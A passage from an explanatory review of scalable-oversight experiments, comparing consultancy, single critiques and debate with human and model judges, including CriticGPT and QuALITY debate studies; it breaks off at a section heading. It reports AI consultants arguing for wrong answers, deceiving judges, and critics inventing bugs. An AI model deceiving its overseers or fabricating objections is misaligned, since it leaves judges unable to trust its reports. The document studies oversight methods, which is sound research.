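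The same researcher suggested that real supervisors might focus on the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong. If they can identify those cases, the share of right answers among the cases they review falls closer to half, and the assigned version is less artificial than it seems.

### Model judges with assigned and chosen sides

Kenton and colleagues report both versions, but they took their open consultancy results from existing sessions with assigned sides, selecting those in which the consultant's side matched the answer that the same model gave when asked directly. The judges in these sessions had therefore been told that the consultant might be defending either answer, and the consultants had none of the training that Roger's argument requires.

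| Task type | Accuracy with sides assigned | Questions on which the model's own choice was right | Accuracy with sides chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden text | Consultancy below debate | 88% | Consultancy above debate |
| Text questions, nothing hidden | Consultancy below debate | 84% | Equal for the strongest judge, consultancy above debate for weaker judges |
| Questions with images | Consultancy below debate | 71% | Roughly equal |

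(Kenton and colleagues call the assigned-side difference on image questions significant in their main text, but in their appendix they exclude it from the differences with low p-values.)

Debate outperformed a single consultant on every type of task when the experimenters assigned the sides, but on none when the model chose its side. When the model chose, judges accepted the consultant's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right, and they were no better at evaluating a lone consultant than they had been with assigned sides. Judging this way scores well with a model that is right 88% of the time but catches almost none of its mistakes. In open debate, judges resisted wrong answers better, but they also agreed with the model less often in general.

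Kenton and colleagues also compared the two kinds of consultancy. Judges did about equally well in both when the consultant defended a right answer, but they did worse in open consultancy when it defended a wrong one. The researchers suggest this is probably because a model chooses the wrong side mostly on hard questions, while an experimenter assigns it regardless of difficulty.

If that is correct, putting error rates from assigned consultancy into the accuracy formula won't predict how people will judge a planner's own mistakes. The planner errs on the hard cases, where the judge is also more likely to miss the error, so assigned consultancy would understate the false acceptance rate in actual use.

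In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary of these results, Roger said they didn't surprise him. He sees open consultancy as a way to get a model to reveal what it believes, and it can't catch cases where the model believes something false. His comments led the team to look for bugs and revise the open results. The main change was higher accuracy for open consultancy.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

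In 2025, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, Jackson Kaunismaa and Arjun Panickssery criticised assigned consultancy as a benchmark. According to Recchia and colleagues, the three proposed a metric for how strongly an oversight method encourages truth-telling over deception.

Judge accuracy can't replace such a metric. If a model chooses its side and is right 75% of the time, a judge who always defers to it is 75% accurate, but the model would earn the same approval for a lie as for the truth. Training the model on those verdicts would not push it towards honesty. A judge who accepts 80% of the same model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones is also 75% accurate, but is twice as likely to reward the truth as a lie.

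The distinction matters a great deal if the verdicts will also train the next planner, but less to someone who has a single plan to approve and mainly wants the right verdict.

### People questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on open consultancy with human judges. In the first, they recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right.

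Participants first gave their own answer, with a probability. Half of them then read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Everyone could question the model for as long as they liked before answering again, and they spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. The guidelines suggested ways to cross-examine the model, such as asking for specific facts first or presenting each answer separately as a true-or-false question.

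People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% of the time after it, so the model helped them. But they would have scored 75% by accepting its original answers. Those who had not seen the two arguments scored 69%, significantly below the model (p = .003), while those who had seen them scored 73%, not significantly below it (p = .37). Improvement did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the researchers could not conclude that the arguments helped overall.

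People were less accurate than the model because they did not reject its wrong answers often enough relative to its right ones. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model's original answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right, so they rejected about 18% of its right answers. To do better than always accepting this model's answers, they had to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones, but they rejected them at only about twice the rate.

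In 20 of those 72 successes, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer during the conversation, despite having given the wrong one earlier. Another twelve had various explanations, including people who seem to have selected the opposite of what they intended. In the other 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

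In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong (p < .001). The researchers did not find that reading both made people less accurate when the model was right, as Kenton and colleagues found with model judges, but there may have been a small loss. Each group had 96 cases where the model was wrong, with 72 correct answers in total. With those numbers, a p-value that low normally requires a difference of about 24 correct answers, but the group that read both arguments led by only about 15 out of 384 overall. This rough calculation suggests that reading both arguments led people to get a few more answers wrong when the model was correct, much as two-sided explanations did in other experiments.

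Reading both arguments also worsened people's Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between a stated probability and the outcome (lower is better). The average score was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them (p = .006). Recchia and colleagues explain that people without the arguments were more confident in the model, which improved their scores because the model was usually right. This advantage might disappear with a less reliable model, so it is weak evidence of how well either group evaluated the answers.

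The researchers also told half the participants about a possible £6 bonus for questioning strategies that improved GPT-3.5's accuracy when it imitated them. This had no significant effect on the results. No strategy produced the ten-point gain required for the bonus. One participant's long conversations did raise the model's score to 84.9%, probably because they gave it more chances to reconsider.

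Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people and AI systems working together did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination typically did worse than the AI alone.

### Guided online research

Participants in the first experiment had little time and no outside sources, so Recchia and colleagues gave those in the second more time and let them use outside sources. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on much the same subjects. For each question, participants read an answer by an early version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using other AI systems.

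Half of them also received a list of research questions, which the same model had written to help them check its answer. One task asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in one word, which according to the model meant crying in one and screaming in the other. The model's first suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of the word for crying. This is a sensible check that someone who knows no Lojban can do with a dictionary.

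The guided group scored 73% and the other group 74% (p = .19). If the groups were about the same size, the reported spread of scores is consistent with a benefit of at most about one percentage point. In the first wave of 67 people, the guided group scored significantly lower (72% compared with 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, when Recchia and colleagues paid $15 for each correct answer and relaxed the time limit.

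The quality of the suggestions may partly explain this result. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a nonexpert in a useful direction. But wherever the model was wrong, experts had judged at least one suggestion likely to help, so people often had a useful lead and either didn't follow it or didn't benefit from it.

After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and confirming each one can make the conclusion seem more likely to be right. The organizer could make the same mistake by confirming the capacities of ten rooms and feeling surer that no speaker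 is double-booked.

The experiment can't fully separate this bias from the difficulty of the questions. The model may have been wrong on the questions where online sources are misleading. If so, people might have leaned towards the wrong answer even without seeing the model's. A proper test would randomly assign some people to research the questions without seeing the model's answers.

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people to work without seeing the model's answers, but outside the randomised experiment. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, and two scored 50% and 58.3%. Seeing the model's answers may have pulled people's scores towards the model's own 75%, helping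 the weakest researchers and holding back the best. Ten people are too few to be sure, but the question matters for choosing expert reviewers for important plans.

### Why conversation worked in an earlier experiment

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Participants described cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts, and the researchers suggested that these strategies contributed to the success. Recchia and colleagues included the same strategies in the guidelines for their first experiment but did not reproduce the benefit.

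In a conference version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 399 of the conversations from 2022, all on questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. Longer conversations did worse, though we might expect them to do better if cross-examination explained the success. People wrote an average of 4.52 messages when they got the right answer and 5.60 when they didn't (p = .013), and they were most accurate when they wrote none. The researchers found the same pattern in a replication with a stronger model.

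They suggest that people may often have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. If a person knows 20% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the rest, the pair scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%. But the gain over the model disappears once the model knows everything the person knows, because the person can then no longer catch any of its errors.

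The conversation lengths are only weak evidence for this account. People are probably more likely both to ask more questions about a hard problem and to get it wrong. Long conversations would then be associated with wrong answers even if questioning helped. The account also doesn't cover the other half of the 2022 experiment, which used QuALITY. People had five minutes and couldn't read the whole story, so they rarely knew the answer in advance. Conversation length had no significant relationship with accuracy there, and the gain may have come from people and the model contributing different skills.

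Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant. They caution that their null results come from simple methods and are weak evidence about others, such as debates with several turns. Human judges have done better with debate than with assigned consultants on questions about texts hidden from the judges, but assigned consultancy is easier to beat than open consultancy. Elasky and colleagues have since compared open consultancy with a critic, and another team let consultants choose their side on claims about the climate.

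Recchia and colleagues point out that knowing what the model has said, or guessing what it would say, may be enough to bias a judge towards the model's answer, even without a consultancy session. In a question-answering experiment, the researcher can hide which answer the model prefers. A planner could likewise submit two plans without revealing its preference, but it usually submits one, and the judge knows who wrote it. The organizer therefore knows that the model recommends the schedule before a critic points out a fault in it.

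## A single critique from an opposing model

With a single critique, the judge reads the planner's answer and a second model's objections to it, then gives a verdict. The judge can confirm a fault the critic has named instead of searching for one.

That saves effort only if faults are easier to confirm than to find. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, make the same assumption and admit that it sometimes fails, because an objection can raise a question as hard as the original.

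### A critic that may agree and one that must attack

Suppose half of all schedules are faulty, and a critic that is free to agree objects to 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. Its objection raises the chance of a fault from 50% to 89%, and its agreement lowers the chance to 18%, before the organizer has considered any of its reasons. A critic told to attack always objects, so its objection leaves the chance at 50% until the organizer checks what it says.

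Saunders and colleagues required their critic to write a critique even when the answer was perfect, but they also trained it to estimate whether an answer had any flaw and whether a given critique was helpful. A developer can use these estimates to withhold critiques of answers that are probably sound, or to show the critiques most likely to be helpful first. This recovers some of the information that is lost when the critic must always object.

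Models may find fault with everything they review, even when they aren't told to attack it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested five models that reviewed claims with known flaws. One of the researchers read a sample of 100 reviews and found criticism in all of them, but only 44 identified the known flaw. The other 56 raised different concerns, so a reader who took any criticism as a sign that the reviewer had found the flaw would have been wrong more often than right.

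A critic that may agree can make the opposite mistake and miss a fault, and its agreement may then reassure the judge.

### People looking for flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked paid reviewers to list as many faults as they could in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer passage. Some reviewers worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from a model, with duplicates removed, and could adopt or edit any of them. The model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the rest and deliberately made some of them misleading, with a flaw that was hard to spot.

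Reviewers listed about 50% more faults with the critiques than without them, in about the same time. Some of the extra faults could have been mistaken, so the researchers also measured how often reviewers found flaws that people had planted. Reviewers found 45% of these flaws with the critiques and 27% without, each with a standard error of about five percentage points.

The people who planted the flaws also judged whether the other complaints were valid. They accepted 71% of complaints from reviewers with critiques and 73% from reviewers without them. Reviewers with critiques made more complaints, so valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. A judge reading the longer list would therefore have more false complaints to dismiss.

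This experiment measured the flaws reviewers found, not whether their final verdicts were correct. The critiques lowered reviewers' average rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 out of 7 to 4.9, and raised the share of summaries in which they found any fault from 54% to 78%. But there was no answer key for summary quality, so nobody knows whether the lower ratings were more accurate.

An earlier attempt came closer to measuring verdicts. Saunders and colleagues had people choose between answers and scored each person's choices against the combined judgment of five people who had no help. Human-written critiques significantly improved accuracy, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small enough to be noise. They later dropped this design because it needed too much labeling to show an effect.

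They also found that a model can recognize a poor answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. In a test without human judges, they used the model's scores to pick an honest summary over a misleading one. Scoring the best of several critiques worked better with more critiques, but its accuracy seemed to level off below that of the model's direct estimate of whether a summary had a flaw. A judge who sees only the critique may therefore miss flaws that the critic can detect but not explain, which is a reason to show the critic's overall verdict as well.

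### Bugs caught and bugs invented

Two years later, another OpenAI team trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code on whether they caught the inserted bug, missed anything serious, or included trivial or invented problems. The team trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would earn high ratings.

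CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time. Training a model to write critiques can make it a much better critic. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much initial training to catch as many inserted bugs without that critique training.

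CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a false one. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one that maximized

predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticized.

A higher λ favors longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers could adjust λ but did not know which value would help human judges most. That depends partly on how long judges take to dismiss a false alarm and how often they believe one.

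Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. Their finished critiques caught about as many bugs as the model's did. They also contained fewer invented bugs than the model's, though still more than critiques by people working alone. This is some evidence that experienced programmers can recognize invented bugs, but a judge who can't read code would have more trouble.

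McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of critiques and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better verdicts. Both of their main test sets consisted of code with known bugs, so they couldn't measure how often a critique would lead someone to reject working code.

The CriticGPT study's closest measure of whether a critique changes a judge's verdict used ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT found a problem in one of these answers, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases said the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor marked down only 6% of the answers that the first had rated flawless.

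The critiques' effect on people may not explain the whole difference between 24% and 6%. The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which probably included more bad ones. If it had flagged a quarter of all the answers, including every answer that a second contractor would have marked down anyway, contractors would have marked down 24% of the flagged answers even if the critiques had changed nobody's mind. Picking out bad answers for review is useful, but it is a different benefit from improving the reviewer's judgment. Some contractors may also have accepted problems that CriticGPT invented.

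### From a noticed fault to a changed verdict

Some recent human studies measured final decisions, but the aids they tested were not opposing critics. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos with help from an AI system that assessed the same videos. The researchers planted errors in some of the system's assessments. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, so they could often tell the difference. But they revised their own ratings nearly as often after a correct assessment (17%) as after a faulty one (21%). Noticing a fault is evidently a separate step from changing a verdict, so counting the faults people notice does not measure whether they change their verdicts.

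*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a more successful aid. Reviewers checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements, with or without an assistant that cited the relevant documents. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, increasing both correct rejections and correct acceptances, and cut their time by 24–34%. Because the assistant helped people find and read the evidence, it is closer to the retrieved passages in the experiments on explanations than to an opposing model's critique.

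*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people reporting illegal online content, who had to choose the legal provision that applied. When the AI was wrong, people chose correctly 28 percentage points more often with "evaluative AI", which generally sets out evidence for and against the options, than with a conventional explanation. As with two-sided explanations, this gain has to be weighed against any loss when the AI is right.

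These studies suggest that people's verdicts can improve when an aid gives them something to check. They don't show whether a critic that may invent faults would have the same effect.

### When a critic helped model judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measures final verdicts on both right and wrong answers, but all the judges are language models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model answer a question and a critic, normally the same model, say whether it agreed and why. Both then made two rounds of speeches before a weaker model judged the answer. The researchers compared this debate with open consultancy. They also tried a short version in which the judge gave a verdict right after the critic's opening critique.

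The tasks were 976 programming problems, which the researchers scored with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Judges saw the full problem and full answer, so a critic could not help just by quoting text they hadn't read.

Because most answers were right, the researchers used macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each class of answer, right or wrong,

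F1 = 2 × correct labels / (2 × correct labels + false labels + missed cases),

where a false label puts an answer in the class by mistake and a missed case leaves one out. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores. If 75% of answers are right, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 43%, because its score on wrong answers is zero.

| Answerer and judge | Task | Full debate minus open consultancy | One critique minus answer alone | Judge did its own checking, answer alone → with critique |
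| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 94% → 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 | 78% → 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 | 98% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 67% → 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 61% → 25% |

(Differences are in points of macro-F1. None of those in the last two rows is significant. The final column covers only correct verdicts.)

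The researchers report a gain of 7 to 16 points. The lower figure comes from rerunning the larger Qwen pairing with a simpler judge prompt, which raised open consultancy's score and cut debate's advantage from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the answerer's defense and look for a failing example, which seem to have made the smaller judge perform worse when it had only one side's argument.

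In the three pairings that gained, wrong acceptances were 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy, while wrong rejections hardly changed. These are shares of all verdicts, so the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, fell by much more. It fell from about 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen pairing and from about 70% to 47% for the Claude pairing.

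The table below uses the counts to compare the answerer's own case directly with a single critique. Each cell gives the approximate false acceptance rate, then the false rejection rate.

| Answerer and judge | Answer alone | Answerer's defense | One critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64%, 6% | 61%, 5% | 30%, 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 41%, 35% | 70%, 4% | 49%, 1% |
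| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 40%, 5% | 42%, 7% | 46%, 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 32%, 21% | 38%, 16% | 32%, 17% |

(The rates assume the same share of wrong answers in every column. The table leaves out Gemini because its answers differed too much between conditions.)

The larger Qwen judge accepted too many wrong answers, and the critique halved that rate. The Claude judge, when working alone, instead rejected about a third of right answers. The answerer's defense nearly eliminated these rejections but led the judge to accept far more wrong answers. The critique also eliminated them, with a much smaller increase in wrong answers accepted. The critic helped the Claude judge mostly by agreeing with right answers, which a critic told to attack could not have done.

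### The critic's advantage over the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critique helps when two conditions hold: the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of repeating them.

Their counts imply that the critic scored roughly 12 to 19 points of macro-F1 higher than the unaided judge in the three pairings that gained. It scored less than a point higher in the smaller Qwen pairing, and lower than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing. A more obvious measure, whether the answerer is better at checking answers than at producing them, did not predict the gains, because this was true in all five pairings. That ability helps a judge only if the judge can't already check the answers equally well.

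The researchers tested the first condition more directly by giving transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing to a judge as strong as the critic. Macro-F1 rose from 66% to 80% when the judge saw only the answer, but stayed at about 85% with a critique. Full debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points, and to a nonsignificant 1.9 with the simpler prompt. A critique seems to raise a weaker judge to about the critic's level but help little when the judge is already near it.

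The evidence for the second condition comes from another model's reading of the transcripts. In one problem, the program had to build a tree with a given number of points and a given total size. The unaided judge tried the examples in the problem, saw that they worked and accepted the code. In the debate, the critic argued that the code allowed totals smaller than any tree could have. The judge confirmed the minimum, constructed a failing case with three points and rejected the code.

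The gpt-oss judge accepted a piece of code with 99% confidence even though the critic had correctly pointed out that the program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program handled zero as a special case. With a critic present, this judge did its own checking in only 16% to 31% of its correct verdicts, compared with 67% to 82% without one.

However, the experiment can't show that checking is necessary. In the three pairings that gained, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of it, so they would have done about as well by copying its verdict. For example, the Claude critic agreed with about 51% of wrong answers, and the judge accepted about 49% of them after reading the critic's opening. Both conditions held in all three of these pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't separate them. The gpt-oss judge couldn't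 have gained by copying either, because its critic was worse than the judge.

This matters for human judges because copying a good critic is another form of deference. The judge reaches the right verdict as long as the critic is good, but has no protection if the critic is wrong or dishonest. Being able to check objections gives the judge some protection against both.

Five pairings is also a very small sample. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and note that the pairings that gained were also the most capable, so general ability could be the cause. The null results rule out gains larger than about three to five points, but smaller gains remain possible. No human checked the labels for how judges reasoned. The researchers recommend that, before relying on a critic, users test whether it outperforms the judge it will assist on a small set of answers with known verdicts.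 If the judges were people, this would require measuring their unaided performance too.

### Rebuttals and a second advocate

Adding rebuttals after the critic's opening had almost no effect. In the three pairings that gained, verdicts with and without the rebuttals agreed on 94% to 99% of questions. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but did not significantly improve the judge's score. Further argument may add little once a critic has named a fault that the judge can check.

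Rebuttals might help more when the critic is wrong. In one programming problem, the critic simulated correct code but left out a step that lowered a counter, and concluded that the code would fail. The answerer pointed out the missing step, and the critic repeated the same mistake. A judge who read only the critique would have had to notice the omission without help. Critics rarely invented faults in the stronger pairings, so the average could hide a benefit from rebuttals when they did. The experiment also doesn't show whether rebuttals are useful in training the models.

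Elasky and colleagues then asked whether the critic helped only by adding text and computation. In a preliminary test on the two Qwen pairings, they replaced the critic with a second consultant that independently wrote and defended its own answer. Macro-F1 rose 2.1 points in the larger pairing (p = .24) and fell 5.6 points in the smaller one (p = .003). This suggests that adding another advocate is not a substitute for adding a critic. But only the larger pairing had gained from a critic, so the test is informative for only that pairing, and the researchers did not run it on the puzzles.

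### How often the objections were invented

In the same experiment, critics who were free to agree objected to right answers in 0.8% to 1.7% of all cases on the puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on code. Elasky and colleagues think critics invent faults more often in code because a false account of what a program does can look plausible to a judge who isn't running it, whereas a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several visible examples.

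Missed faults were the more common error in every pairing. The critics agreed with about a fifth to a half of the wrong answers, usually because they checked an answer against the answerer's interpretation of the problem. An organizer who took a critic's agreement as proof that a schedule had no conflicts would often be wrong.

Even if a critic rarely objects to right answers, most of its objections can be false alarms when nearly all answers are right. In the larger Qwen pairing, about 74% of the answers were right. The critic objected to about 73% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, and about 85% of its objections were to wrong answers. With the same error rates, that share would have fallen to about 63% if 90% of the answers had been right, and to about 13% if 99% had been right. A human judge who saw that many false alarms might stop reading the objections.

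### Two proposers who are both wrong

Elasky and Nakasako had reported a very different result in *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* three months earlier, in February 2026. They often used two rival proposers instead of a proposer and a critic. Each proposer wrote its own solution and argued for it, and the judge could accept both, one or neither.

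On coding problems, GPT-5-mini served as both proposers and the smaller GPT-5-nano as the judge. The judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% under double consultancy (in which the proposers argued without answering each other), and 90% under debate. Debate's worse results came mostly from rounds where both solutions were wrong. In those rounds, the judge's verdicts were correct 62% of the time under double consultancy and 11% under debate.

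The researchers' explanation was that a judge who sees two confident opponents answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. If the false acceptance rate counts each solution separately, this can't fully explain the 90% rate, because a judge who always accepted exactly one of two wrong solutions would accept only 50% of them. The judge must often have accepted both, and the researchers saw preliminary signs of a bias towards calling both correct. Each proposer's reply to an objection may have made its solution look tested, because the judge couldn't tell that the reply was wrong.

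In their May paper with Goyal, they put much of the blame on the coding problems. Their later audit flagged faults in 646 of the 1,140 original problems, although they had already repaired some before the February experiment. One problem asked for a series covering every day in a range, including both ends, so January 1 to 10 should give ten entries, but the test required nine. Both proposers wrote solutions that produced ten, which the judge accepted and the test marked wrong. Since both GPT-5-mini proposers passed the tests in 82% of rounds, problems like this one could account for many of the remaining "wrong" solutions.

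Faulty tests alone don't explain why the judge accepted so many more of these solutions in debate than under double consultancy, because both used the same tests. Debate may have made the judge better at recognizing solutions that met the written instructions but failed a bad test, in which case some of the 90% were not mistakes. Or the judge may have been credulous, as the researchers first thought. Rerunning the two-proposer debates on the repaired problems would help distinguish these explanations.

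A single critic avoids one difficulty of this format, because it can dispute an answer without giving the judge a rival answer to evaluate. But having only one proposer was not enough to make debate work in February. Across 16 comparisons, half of them with one proposer and a critic, debate did worse than consultancy in 11, tied in four and won in one. The win came on the puzzles, with one proposer, when the models wrote four versions of each speech and used the highest-scoring one. The later experiment also used different models, different tasks and a different score, so its better results can't all be attributed to the change of format.

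## Debate about a text the judge cannot read

Debate has helped human judges most on questions about a story that only the debaters can read. Nearly all of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They differ mainly in who argues, who judges and how long the debate lasts.

### Stories, quotations and scores

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* set the pattern for later work. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters. They chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right with unlimited time. They dropped questions that a sentence or two could settle. The judge chose between the right answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had most often named as the best decoy.

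The judge never saw the story, and background knowledge was little help with an invented plot. In 91% of debates, the judge's starting probability was within five points of 50%. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns replying. Between rounds, the judge could ask questions and gave a probability for each answer. Each speech was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be highlighted quotation. Debaters could misdescribe the story, but they could not fake a highlighted quotation. On average, one round could reveal at most 1.8% of the story.

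The judge decided when to stop and received a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability the judge gave the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Judges maximize their expected score by reporting what they really believe and stopping once another round is unlikely to tell them much. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1.

For comparison, the researchers ran assigned consultancies. The consultant had twice as much space per speech as a debater, so a round could contain as much argument and quotation as a debate round.

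### One question, argued three ways

Michael and colleagues published several transcripts on a single question, which they describe as cherry-picked. The question is about "The Cool War", a story in which a Russian spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cuban agents. The judge had to decide whether he did so to use them as scapegoats, which was the correct answer, or to have them cause trouble for the Americans.

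In the debate between two people, the debater with the right answer first quoted a passage in which the arrested Cubans say that "a fat little Russian" framed them. The opponent quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge leaned 70% towards the wrong answer and asked whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov. The first debater then quoted a line in which Pashkov calls himself short and fat. The judge moved to 60% for the right answer but asked how Pashkov had framed anyone.

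The first debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov left in a stolen car an invoice he had taken from the Cubans. The judge had also asked the opponent for the full scene of the sale, and the passage the opponent quoted supported the first debater because it showed Pashkov slipping the invoice into his pocket. The judge ended 99% confident in the right answer, noting that the opponent had not contested any of the evidence for it.

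Another judge considered the same question with a single human consultant, who argued for the wrong answer. This consultant used the same line about disturbances near the United States. The judge asked what evidence a dishonest debater might use for the other answer. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but left out the planted invoice and their claim that someone had framed them. The consultant had pasted in the passage where Pashkov pockets the invoice, but the judge could not have known that it mattered. After eleven speeches, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence but suspected that the consultant was hiding something.

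When two copies of GPT-4 debated the question, they kept returning to the line about disturbances and disagreeing about what it meant. The judge called the argument circular and stopped at 65% confidence in the right answer, up from 60% at the start.

### From no benefit to a ten-point lead

In the first experiments with QuALITY, reported in 2022 by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved people's accuracy. Michael and colleagues point to several differences that might explain why their debates did better. Parrish's judges could read the story for 90 seconds and may have learned more from skimming it than from the debaters. The judges also couldn't question the debaters. And since a debate ended after at most one refutation, debaters had less reason to avoid claims that an opponent could expose later.

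Michael's team recruited 19 people to debate and judge, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. They held 413 sessions in 2023, all with human judges, some with human advocates and others with GPT-4.

| Advocates and protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (limit 500 characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
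| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

With human advocates, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = .04, or .049 after allowing for differences between judges). Human debate was also the only condition in which judges' average score, −0.89, was above the −1 they would have received for answering 50% without hearing anyone. In the other conditions, they averaged below −1.

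The comparison was not randomised. The researchers introduced consultancy in June, four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over that time. Judges learned whether they were right after each session and met to discuss their mistakes. By the time these meetings became regular, the judges had plenty of practice with human debates but were still learning how to handle consultants. Some of debate's lead may therefore come from the judges' greater practice with it.

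Dishonest human consultants got judges to accept the wrong answer 40% of the time. If consultants argued for each side equally often, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges rejected the right answer about 12% of the time. GPT-4 produced the opposite pattern, with judges accepting only 13% of its wrong answers but rejecting 26% of its right ones. GPT-4 was bad at lying, and judges learned that they could often expose its lies by asking it to summarize the whole story or make the case for the other answer. Judges who caught a lie knew which answer to choose, but those who didn't could never be sure that GPT-4 was honest.

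GPT-4 was also a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated it worse at responding to its opponent. Michael and colleagues think that AI consultancy scored well because the model couldn't deceive, and that these weaknesses in arguing kept AI debate from scoring any better.

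They infer that as advocates become more skilled, debate will improve and consultancy will get worse. With people as advocates instead of GPT-4, debate did six points better and consultancy six points worse, but neither change is statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the combined difference of twelve points has a standard error of about eight, so it could easily be chance. GPT-4 also differs from the student debaters in more than skill, because its developers had trained it to be honest and helpful.

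### Better debaters and worse consultants

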